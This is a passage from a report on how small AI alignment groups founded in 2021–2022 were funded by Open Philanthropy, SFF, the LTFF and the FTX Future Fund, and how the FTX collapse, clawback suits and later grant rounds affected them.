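# Grant funding and survival among small AI alignment groups founded in 2021–2022

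## The groups founded in 2021–2022 and the funders behind them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, including systems far more capable than any that exist now. In 2021 and 2022, founders set up dozens of small groups to do or support this research. Most relied on grants from four funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth funded it, when even the oldest of the new groups was less than two years old.

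### Why the groups appeared when they did

The Alignment Research Center, one of the new groups, says that machine-learning systems can behave as though they have goals, yet their builders find it hard to understand or control what the systems are trying to do. It expects current methods to produce severely misaligned systems if developers scale them up far enough.

Much of the field's earlier work was theoretical because no system was capable enough to show the problem. That changed with language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. In an October 2021 question-and-answer post, Redwood Research, then a new group of ten people in Berkeley, California, described one of its first experiments. Staff trained a model to complete fiction, then tried to modify it so that it never continued a story with someone getting hurt. They used adversarial training, in which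 people look for inputs that still make the model fail and researchers train it again on those failures. Injury in a story stood in for any behaviour that a developer would want a powerful system never to show. Redwood's staff did not expect the finished procedure to work on superhuman systems. They wanted a baseline for judging more advanced methods, and practice with the details that those methods would share. They also guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work that the models of the day already allowed.

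Money was the other condition. When asked what it would take for the field to employ a thousand people, Redwood's staff listed worthwhile projects, institutions to house them, and people as the bottlenecks, but not funding. They estimated that the field had roughly 100 researchers and thought another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI, described the same gap in their July 2022 launch post, saying that academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no hiring pipeline, while capable newcomers had no way in.

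Funding for AI safety appears to have been plentiful in 2021. *Redwood Research Group Inc*, ProPublica's collection of Redwood's tax filings, shows $13.9 million in contributions that year, the group's first. Redwood alone is not the best evidence, but other organizations also received large gifts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of donors with data to the end of 2024, reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million in 2021 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, and that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. The FTX Future Fund opened a few months later. A founder with a plausible plan could reasonably expect to find a donor, though probably not one who would commit for long.

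### Which groups belong to the cohort

"The cohort" here means independent groups that began in 2021 or 2022, had about 30 staff or fewer in late 2022, and described their purpose as doing or supporting AI alignment research. These groups were all at a similar age when the FTX money disappeared. The cohort excludes groups inside larger institutions because they can outlast their grants.

Deciding which groups qualify takes some judgement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started in May 2021 but is too large. Thomas and Eli (2022) estimated in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that it had around 35 technical staff by August 2022, and it has since raised billions of dollars from investors. Ought, a research group with about ten employees, is small enough but was founded around 2018. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together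 in research teams, also began in 2018.

University laboratories are also excluded, because the university employs the professor and enrols the students, so the end of a grant does not close the laboratory. David Krueger's group at Cambridge had seven students, and Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley had nine doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The same funders may well have paid for much of their work, since *An Overview* estimates that donors such as Open Philanthropy support most academic groups in AI safety. Team Shard, four to six people who from spring 2022 studied how training gives a model its values, is harder to classify. It is excluded because it was an informal collaboration, with no organisation whose survival anyone could track.

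Redwood belongs in the cohort only because the size limit is "about" 30. Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data, lists 38 employees for 2022, while Thomas and Eli counted 12 to 15 research staff. The figures are compatible because an American charity's tax return counts everyone it employed at any point in the year, including people who left, and Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups.

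The training programme MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars) is a borderline case of an independent group because it began as a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It qualifies as independent because its grants went to a separate charity, not to the university.

The rule does not require a group to be a charity. Conjecture, a London company, had raised $25 million from venture capitalists by the time of *An Overview*. It is a useful comparison because its survival depended much less on the four funders.

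In the roster below, an asterisk marks an entry with weaker documentation and a dash marks an open one.

| Group | Began | Purpose | Legal form | Staff in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Alignment experiments on language models | Charity | 12–15 researchers; 38 employees over the year |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Alignment theory; tests for dangerous abilities | Charity | 3 researchers in August; 8 employees over the year |
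| MATS | 2021 | Research training under a mentor | Sponsored project | – |
| Nonlinear | about 2021* | Prizes, and one application to many funders | – | – |
| AI Safety Support | about 2021* | Help for people entering the field | Charity* | – |
| ALTER | about 2021* | Alignment theory and policy work in Israel | Charity* | – |
| Aligned AI | February 2022 | Extending an AI's goals correctly to new situations | Company* | 2–5 researchers |
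| Center for AI Safety | about March 2022 | Research, benchmarks and courses for machine-learning researchers | Charity | 7–10 |
| Conjecture | April 2022 | Study of model internals; language models as research aids | Company | about 20 |
| FAR AI | July 2022 | Engineers for other researchers' alignment projects | Sponsored project, then charity | 4 leaders, perhaps 5 engineers |
| Encultured AI | August 2022 | A multiplayer video game as a test world for AI | Company* | about 3 |
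| Apart Research | 2022* | Short research contests and mentoring | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 2022* | Data and forecasts on AI progress | Sponsored project* | – |
| PIBBSS | 2022* | Fellowships for natural and social scientists | Sponsored project* | – |

Epoch AI measures the growth of AI and does not try to align it, so it is the loosest fit among these groups. This report includes it as support for alignment research because funders and researchers in the field use its figures to plan.

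Seven of these groups appear in Thomas and Eli's August 2022 survey, which supplies most of the headcounts. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on it and expected some errors, and several of the numbers have question marks. The survey's date makes it especially useful, because it cannot have omitted groups for failing after November. Later directories may have omitted such groups, so a count based on them can overstate survival, an error known as survivorship bias. The roster still has some of this bias, since some groups on it that are not in the survey are familiar today partly because they lasted.

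"Founded" can also refer to different events. FAR AI dates its beginning to July 2022 in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), but Open Philanthropy refers to support for the Fund for Alignment Research in October 2021, and the group did not incorporate until October 2022. For Conjecture and Encultured AI, the roster gives the month of the public announcement, and work may have started earlier. ARC's 2022 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, gives 2021 as the year of formation. These discrepancies don't change which groups are in the cohort, but an earlier start would exclude Nonlinear, AI Safety Support and ALTER, so their membership is provisional.

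### The four funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually runs two grant rounds a year, in which a panel recommends where Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and sometimes other donors, should give. It has made grants since 2019, mostly to organisations.

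The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from the public and larger funders. It is part of EA Funds, a group of funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. Most LTFF grants are small and go to individuals and new projects. *An Overview* puts the fund's median AI safety grant at $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's median.

The FTX Future Fund gave away money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It operated in public from February 2022 until FTX failed that November.

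These four funders were not entirely separate. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so a group with grants from both depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money. Funders and groups also had people in common. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on the boards of both Redwood and ARC in 2022, as did Paul Christiano, who ran ARC. Such ties could plausibly help a funder judge these groups better than it judges strangers, or make them harder to refuse. A link between funding and survival among these groups could therefore reflect connections as well as money.

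### How grants reach a group, and how long they last

General support goes to an organisation as a whole, and its leaders decide how to spend it, while a project grant pays for a particular piece of work. FAR AI had both. Open Philanthropy gave it one grant for salaries and equipment so that Ethan Perez, one of its leaders, could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. The group also used general support to offer its engineers to other researchers for free. The distinction matters when another source of money fails, because a group can spend general support on rent or payroll but normally needs the funder's consent to do that with a project grant.

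Some new groups cannot receive a charitable grant because they are not legal entities. They use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds their money, usually for a percentage. FAR AI's *Financials and Transparency* names Players Philanthropy Fund as its sponsor for most of 2022. MATS had a similar arrangement. Open Philanthropy paid for the first two MATS student cohorts through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists research groups. For the third, it paid AI Safety Support, itself one of the new groups.

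Sponsorship saves founders months of paperwork, but it makes the money harder to trace. A grant for MATS appears in its sponsor's accounts, so a search of the list of recipients for MATS may miss it. Likewise, a large grant to AI Safety Support may be for a project it sponsors rather than for its own work.

Runway is the time a group can operate on the money it already holds. Suppose a group of five spends $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month. *An Overview* gives a rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice their gross salary once taxes, insurance, office space and computing are included, so this budget covers five salaries of $100,000. That is modest compared with the $150,000 median that *An Overview* estimates for Conjecture. A 12-month grant of $1 million gives the group 12 months of runway on the day the money arrives.

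After six months, the group has $500,000 left, enough for another six months. If the founders hire a sixth person on the same terms, monthly spending rises to $100,000 and the runway drops to five months. If the funder needs four months to decide on a renewal, the founders must then apply by the end of month seven, with only seven months of work to show. If the funder had promised the grant in two halves and never paid the second, the money would have lasted only six months.

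Redwood finished 2021 with net assets of $11.6 million after spending $2.3 million in that first, partial year. At that rate the money would have lasted about five years. In 2022 it spent $12.8 million, and at that rate the same reserve would have lasted about 11 months without new contributions. Runway therefore depends on a group's hiring plans as much as on its grants, and two groups with equal awards may be able to keep operating for very different lengths of time after losing a funder.

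### Four fates

Each group in the cohort has had one of four outcomes. A group continued if it kept its purpose and remained a separate organisation. It changed course if the organisation survived but took up another purpose. It merged if another organisation absorbed it, and it closed if it no longer operates.

This report judges a group's purpose by the same broad standard as the membership rule. A group that drops one line of alignment research for another has continued, even if several people lost their jobs in the switch. A company that stops presenting alignment as its aim and sells ordinary software has changed course. Taking a new name or leaving a fiscal sponsor to become a charity does not affect how a group is classified. A group that sends one team off to form a new organisation has continued as long as the rest carries on.

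A group counts as merged if its programme and staff moved together to another organisation, and as closed if its staff left for separate jobs, even if all of them still work on alignment. A small group may close because it has finished what it set out to do, or because its founders decide they can do the work better elsewhere, so closure does not imply that the research was poor.

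## What the FTX Future Fund gave, promised and lost

The FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022). It passed $100 million within about four months of opening.

### How the fund chose its grants

The fund's staff treated 2022 as a trial of different ways to give away money. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) divides the fund's first 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, among three channels.

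| Channel | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

The columns for money do not add up exactly because the figures are rounded.

Regranting means giving chosen people a budget from which they recommend grants. The fund began with a pilot of 20 people in late February and expanded it to more than 100 in early April. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with most near the bottom of that range. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial.

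Regrantors recommended promising people and projects to the fund. The staff presumed they would approve each recommendation and checked mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community. They typically decided within 72 hours, and in one case in less than 24, which allowed a law student to turn down a law firm's offer and work on biosecurity policy. The fund also paid regrantors for their work. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself, and regrantors who made good use of their budgets could get more. Another 50 or so people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget.

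The system was fast because it left most of the judgement to the regrantors, which also made founders' contacts important. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors. Several readers defended this in the comments on the June report, saying that applicants would otherwise flatter regrantors or tailor projects to them, though one of these readers accepted that secrecy could allow favouritism. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, so perhaps 50 people had made all 168 grants. To get a regrant, a new alignment group probably needed to know one of them, or someone who did.

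The open call was supposed to reach people without such contacts. It ran for three weeks from 28 February, with a short form, a published list of project ideas and a publicity campaign on Twitter. The fund received over 1,700 applications and accepted 69, about 4%. First reviewers gave roughly 340 applications at least six points out of ten, and about 60 of the 69 came from that group. Beckstead and colleagues were disappointed with the results. Most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. One reader suggested that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to form a fundable plan. The staff found the process slow and had no plans to repeat it in the next couple of months, so by the summer a new group needed the attention of a regrantor or the staff to be funded.

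More than half the money went to grants the staff chose themselves. The two largest went to Longview Philanthropy ($15 million), which makes grants itself, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (about $14 million), which runs conferences and supports student groups. The staff expected that other donors would have funded the best of these grants anyway, but most of the regrants seemed to them to be ones they would not otherwise have heard of. If they were right, regrant recipients may have had the fewest alternatives when the fund failed.

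### How much reached the new alignment groups

AI received more grants than any other cause, 76 of 262, but only about 15% of the money. Effective altruism ($34 million) and protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) both received more money.

Two grants of $5 million each made up about half of the AI total. A regrantor gave one to Ought, the older research group, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. The second was a staff-led grant. The remaining 74 grants totaled roughly $10 million, an average of about $135,000. At $200,000 a year per employee, as in the earlier runway example, the average grant would pay for one person for about eight months.

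Many of those grants went to individuals. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Other grants paid for events or courses, including up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme that taught machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students. The largest AI grant Beckstead and colleagues describe from the open call was $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his collaborators at Cornell University, so it falls outside the cohort.

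Archived copies of the fund's public list, one group's statement and a court filing together give grant figures for five groups in the cohort.

| Group | Amount | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | Payments, according to FTX |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | A grant that ARC says it received |
| ALTER | $320,000 | An award on the fund's list |
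| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | An award on the fund's list |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | An award on the fund's list |

These add up to about $8.4 million, of which the Center for AI Safety received more than three-quarters. The total mixes payments with awards, so it only roughly shows what the groups could spend. Other groups in the cohort may also have received FTX money, perhaps under a fiscal sponsor's name.

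The size of each grant matters more than the total. The Center for AI Safety had seven to ten staff in 2022. At $200,000 per person a year, its $6.5 million would have covered ten people for more than three years, while Apart's $95,000 would have covered one person for less than six months. Losing the Future Fund could therefore mean losing a possible second grant for one group and a large part of the planned budget for another.

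The FTX Future Fund gave $250,000 to launch Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts in many fields. Some third-party copies of the fund's grant list wrongly attribute this grant to Apollo Research, an AI safety group founded in 2023, after the fund had closed. The Long-Term Future Fund would also be easy to confuse with the FTX Future Fund, but the two had no direct affiliation.

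### November 2022

The fund had planned to finish its regranting trial around the start of October and then review the results. On 10 November its whole team resigned in an open letter, saying there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the court later valued what FTX owed its customers as of that date (Fortune, *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*, 2024).

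The effect on each group depended on how far its grant had progressed. Groups that had received their money still had it, though FTX's creditors might now have a claim on it. Groups with grants that the fund had agreed to but not paid lost the money and were in practice left waiting on a bankrupt donor. Groups still in talks with the fund lost only the prospect of a grant, but a founder might already have hired staff in expectation of it.

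The Future Fund team did not total the unpaid commitments, but the June report gives some idea of how much money people might have been expecting. Staff were likely to make about $25 million in grants soon, and regrantors had used only $31 million of the $100 million or more set aside for them. Neither the $25 million nor the unused regranting money was promised to anyone in particular. The fund must have made some of those grants by November, so the amount outstanding was probably smaller.

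### How a bankrupt company can recover a gift

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its remaining property forms an estate, which its managers use to pay creditors. They can also try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. FTX's new chief executive, John J. Ray III, could bring two main kinds of clawback claim.

A preference claim recovers payments that a failing company made to some creditors ahead of others. It usually covers the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX means payments from about 13 August 2022. The payment must have settled an existing debt, which a gift normally does not do, although an instalment due under a signed grant agreement might.

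Fraudulent-transfer claims are a greater danger to charities. Federal bankruptcy law allows an estate to recover transfers from the two years before the filing, and state laws can reach back further. The estate can succeed by showing that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received less than reasonable value in return. The recipient need not have known about the fraud. A supplier who sold computers to FTX in good faith could answer that FTX had received equal value, but a charity usually gives its donor nothing that creditors could use.

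The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so every grant it paid was inside the two-year period. In its case against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and the AI Alignment Forum, FTX listed transfers on 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. Only the last three fell within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing. PacerMonitor's docket for the case, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists it under fraudulent transfer and a general heading for recovering property, but not under preference. FTX's suit against its former executive Ryan Salame, also on PacerMonitor (2024), is listed under both fraudulent transfer and preference.

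The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 shields certain charitable gifts from recovery when the donor goes bankrupt. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has argued that the law would be much better if it covered gifts from companies and foundations as well as individuals. A commenter replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX, because the Act does not protect gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. The commenter also thought that a broad exemption, or a much shorter period for recovery, would encourage the owners of a failing business to give its money to favoured charities, which could do some of their work with it while creditors got nothing from the gift.

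Habryka has also pointed out that several judges, while ruling against charities under the existing law, called for it to change. Both sides have a reasonable point, but the result is harsh for a small group, which may have to repay a grant even after spending it exactly as the donor asked.

A bankruptcy estate generally has two years after filing to bring claims to recover past payments, so the FTX estate had until November 2024. Before then, a group that still held FTX money could not safely plan on spending it.

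### What the recipients gave back

In 2022, ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent. Later that year, ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that it thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the sum aside and said it would return it once it was clear how to do so responsibly. In 2024 it paid the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less its legal and administrative costs.

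ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. The sum would have paid all eight people on its 2022 tax return for about nine months at $200,000 each. ARC thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, particularly on projects they would not otherwise have started.

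The Center for AI Safety received more, but much less is public about its case. On 25 October 2023, FTX asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the group, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX said it had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. The payments ran from May to September, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, so some may also have fallen within the 90 days.

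FTX wanted records of the payments and any agreements and communications between the center and FTX, its affiliates or its former executives. Its lawyers claimed that the center had refused to give an account voluntarily after a telephone call in August and emails in early October. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* also reports that the center rejected a request from FTX. These reports rely on FTX's side of the dispute. A subpoena is only a demand for information, so the motion does not establish that the center owed anything or later repaid any of the money. The $6.5 million is best treated as money the center received but did not necessarily keep.

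Habryka's experience suggests another reason for a group to stay silent. He did not answer some of the estate's messages in 2023, which FTX later complained about in court. He says he spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and every one he asked advised him to wait, because it was not yet clear whether the estate could settle such claims and the estate might use anything he said against him. He now thinks the advice was something of a mistake.

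Lightcone is older than the cohort, but its dispute is the best documented of the three. According to Habryka's 2024 account, it received around $4 million in grants from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its two forums and a shared office. FTX also put up a $1 million deposit for a property purchase that Lightcone completed on 4 November 2022. The deposit was due back just as FTX was failing, and the firm holding it could not reach anyone at FTX. FTX still included the deposit in its claim of about $5 million.

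Habryka says that he offered FTX about $700,000, a large share of what Lightcone had left, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer. A commenter calculated that the offer was about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. FTX sued on 13 May 2024. The defendants included the FTX Foundation and the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills and was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. Another defendant was Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a corporation Habryka had set up for future projects, which he says had never done anything beyond holding a $50 deposit. Lightcone's grants had gone through its sponsor, so the sponsor also faced legal risk. Any charity that held FTX money for one of the new alignment groups could have faced the same risk.

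The Center for Applied Rationality asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had never been part of FTX's estate, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says*. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, so the court never had to decide the point for it. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, Habryka says Lightcone gave back around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees. If the grants came to $4 million, the settlement was about 43% of them and the fees were about $600,000.

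Lightcone did not have the $1.7 million for the settlement, so Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provided it as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's panels recommend for Lightcone until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million. The settlement therefore took money mainly from Lightcone's future budgets, when its annual spending had already fallen from about $8 million to about $3 million. Habryka says the legal defence took most of his energy for a year. A defence that demanding would be hard for a group of five people even if they won.

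Richer recipients could repay their grants. Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, asked the court to approve a settlement for all of the $22.5 million it had received in 2022, according to *Habryka's Quick takes*. Stanford University had received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities, largely for pandemic research, and said in 2023 that it would return its gifts (Fortune, 2023). The share each recipient repaid seems to have depended more on how much money it had left and who would help than on how it had used the grant. This reading is tentative because it rests on a few cases, each with its own legal facts.

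*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is an account by the recipient of a much smaller grant, $33,000, who still held about $6,000 of it after the legal obligation to return it had lapsed in 2024. The recipient concluded that keeping stolen money would be wrong anyway, and favoured sending it to the estate or giving it to another cause. For most of the small grants on the fund's list, there is no public record of what the recipients did.

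By 2024 the estate had recovered far more than expected when ARC promised to return its grant. Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter* reported that FTX proposed to pay 98% of its non-government creditors at least 118% of their claims. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, so it could perhaps have kept the grant. But the plan valued claims at November 2022 prices. Using Blockworks' round figures, a customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $20,000 and would receive $23,600, while the coin had risen to about $62,000. Many customers did not consider that full repayment, which makes ARC's decision to return the grant easier to understand.

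### Why the published totals differ

Beckstead and colleagues put the fund's AI grants at $20 million by about mid-June. A later estimate, which runs to August, is about $32 million. The two figures are compatible, because the fund had spent about $5 million a month on AI since it opened and would have needed only a slightly faster pace to spend another $12 million over the next two months or so. Even the August estimate may miss some of the last grants, since payments to the Center for AI Safety continued until September and FTX was still sending money to Lightcone in October.

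The total also depends on which grants are counted as AI. By June the fund had recorded a staff-led grant of $2 million to Lightcone, partly for an office used by effective altruism organisations. The fund cannot have classed this grant as AI, because its only staff-led AI grant was worth $5 million, but a broader count of support for AI safety would include at least part of it. The $15 million for Longview is also hard to classify, because Longview was to pass it on to projects in several fields.

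Some totals of FTX funding count awards and others count payments, and a group's own figures may subtract money it returned. Lightcone's funding chart deducts its $1.7 million settlement from its FTX money. Totals can also include gifts from other parts of the FTX business, which Stanford began receiving in November 2021, three months before the Future Fund opened.

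## What the other three funders gave before and after November 2022

After the Future Fund closed, young alignment groups had three large funders left to approach. SFF gave about as much in 2022 as in 2021, and far more in 2023. The LTFF nearly ran out of money in 2023. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the three, said it would have to raise its standard for new grants.

### How the S-process divides money

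SFF recommends most of its grants through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Each round has a panel of five or six recommenders. For every application, a recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. SFF calls this estimate a marginal value function. It normally falls as the applicant gets more money, because a sensible applicant pays for its best plans first.

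Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to divide between two applicants, X and Y. She rates the first dollar to X at 10 and thinks the value of each additional dollar falls evenly to zero by the time X has $100,000. She rates the first dollar to Y at 4, falling evenly to zero at $80,000. The units are arbitrary, since she only uses them to compare applicants.

She gives each dollar to whichever applicant would make better use of it. X gets the first $60,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 4, the value of Y's first dollar. After that, she splits the money so that the next dollar is worth the same for both. Another $1,000 lowers that value by 0.1 for X but only 0.05 for Y, so Y gets $2 for every $1 that goes to X.

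| Spent so far | X has | Y has | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 (X) |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 4 (either) |
| $90,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | 3 (either) |
| $100,000 | $73,300 | $26,700 | 2.67 (either) |

Algebra gives the same answer. If X gets x thousand dollars and Y gets the rest, the marginal values are equal when 10 − x/10 = 4 − (100 − x)/20, so X gets about $73,000 and Y about $27,000. Moving another $1,000 from Y to X would do more harm than good, because each dollar Y lost would be worth slightly more than 2.67 and each dollar X gained would be worth slightly less.

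The donor similarly rates how useful it would be to give each recommender another dollar to allocate. SFF's software then simulates many ways of sharing the budget among the recommenders. The donor can adjust the results before settling the final amounts.

A second recommender has her own $100,000 and thinks X is worthless. She gives X nothing, but X still has its $73,000 from the first recommender. Both recommenders think a third applicant, Z, is fairly good and value its first dollar at 2. Z gets nothing if both can spend their whole budgets on dollars they value more highly. A committee that funded only what all its members liked would fund Z and refuse X. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) says it designed the process to "favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

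This probably helps young alignment groups, because researchers disagree about which approaches could work and a new group has few results to persuade sceptics with. But it makes a group's income depend on who is on the panel. Membership changes between rounds, and some recommenders stay anonymous, so a group could lose its only strong supporter without knowing it or changing its work.

According to the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), each recommender in that round could veto the panel's public endorsement of a grant. The donor could still make the grant, but it would not appear among the round's results. In 2022 SFF instead put an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. Only one grant, to an environmental law group, got an asterisk that year.

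Applicants can also get money before a round ends, through SFF's Speculation Grants. SFF subtracts the early payment from the final award, but the applicant keeps the early payment even if it was larger. In the first half of 2022, the Language Model Safety Fund received $340,000 of its $582,000 as Speculation Grants.

### SFF's grants to the cohort

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a list of the grants it has recommended in each round. The amounts below are for groups in the cohort, in thousands of dollars. A dash means the group does not appear for that year. The amounts for 2025 and 2026 include sums that SFF marks separately, which seem to be pledges to match other donations.

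| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | – | 524 | 3,555 | 383 | 919 | 875 |
| ARC | – | 2,179 | 3,247 | 197 | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | 931 | 2,468 | 289 | 492 |
| Redwood Research | – | 1,274 | 1,098 | – | – | – |
| PIBBSS | – | – | 186 | – | 1,014 | 564 |
| MATS | – | – | 442 | 639 | 289 | – |
| Epoch AI | – | – | – | 600 | – | 646 |
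| Nonlinear | – | 599 | – | – | – | – |
| ALTER | – | 400 | 23 | – | 82 | – |
| Apart Research | – | – | – | 294 | – | – |
| AI Safety Support | 200 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | 200 | 4,976 | 9,482 | 4,581 | 2,593 | 2,577 |
| **Share of all SFF grants** | 1% | 27% | 30% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

Almost all of these grants are for general support, but in 2024 the Center for AI Safety received $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips.

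In 2021, when most of the cohort had barely started, nearly all of SFF's money went to older organisations. The first 2022 round was the first to include several of the new groups. Redwood received $1.274 million, Nonlinear $599,000 and ALTER $400,000, together about a quarter of the round's $8.7 million. The Language Model Safety Fund was probably an early form of FAR AI, or part of it, because it worked on the same problem as FAR AI's first Open Philanthropy grant and used the same fiscal sponsor. If so, FAR AI's total for 2022 was $1.1 million, and the cohort's share of SFF's grants that year was about 31%.

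The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $9.5 million in its second 2022 round, including $2.179 million to ARC and $524,000 to FAR AI. These grants may or may not have been a response to the FTX collapse, because the recommenders could have chosen them before or after 11 November. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) dates the round only to the second half of the year. It names FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity for FAR AI's grant, and that charity was not incorporated until October, so SFF must have completed the entry in October at the earliest.

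SFF's second round of 2022 was ordinary in size, which does not suggest a rescue either. Its two rounds in 2021 came to $9.8 million and $9.6 million. Still, ARC's award was larger than the $1.25 million it had received from FTX, and it must have made it easier for ARC to set that money aside, whatever the recommenders knew.

The increase came in the first half of 2023, when SFF recommended about $20.1 million, more than in the whole of 2021 or 2022. The cohort did well that year largely because a few of its members received large grants. ARC's evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, received $3.247 million, and FAR AI received two grants totalling $3.091 million. Together, these grants made up almost a third of the round. Redwood received another $1.098 million.

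*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $325,000 for the evaluations team's grant, almost exactly a tenth of the figure on SFF's list. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. SFF's figure is more likely to be right, but its list is not always final. The list gives $150,000 for a 2022 grant to Longview Philanthropy that the round's announcement put at $200,000.

For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) estimated that $9 million to $21 million would be available. The fund granted about $11.2 million, near the bottom of that range. The Center for AI Safety received $909,000, up from $22,000 in the previous round, while ALTER received $23,000, about 6% of what it had received in early 2022. At $200,000 a year per employee, $23,000 would pay one person for about six weeks. Changes this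 large would be difficult for a small group to plan around, even with a donor who was giving more overall.

The Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn as a donor in 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The grants listed under its name that year totalled about $1.5 million and went mostly to policy organisations, so they did little for the cohort.

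Three groups in the cohort do not appear on SFF's list: Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI. All three seem to have been companies, and SFF first invited applications from for-profit companies in the second half of 2023. Conjecture had venture capital by then. SFF may have turned the other two down, or they may never have applied.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage

The LTFF's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers January 2022 to April 2023. In those 16 months the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 50.0% of the applications it considered in full and 37.4% of all applications, including those it rejected immediately. The Future Fund's open call had accepted about 4%. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

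An applicant therefore had a much better chance at the LTFF than in the Future Fund's open call, but could expect much less money. The new alignment groups received only about $0.9 million from the LTFF over the period, roughly 7% of what it paid out:

- $316,000 for MATS in June 2022, and another $27,000 for the management of its first two cohorts
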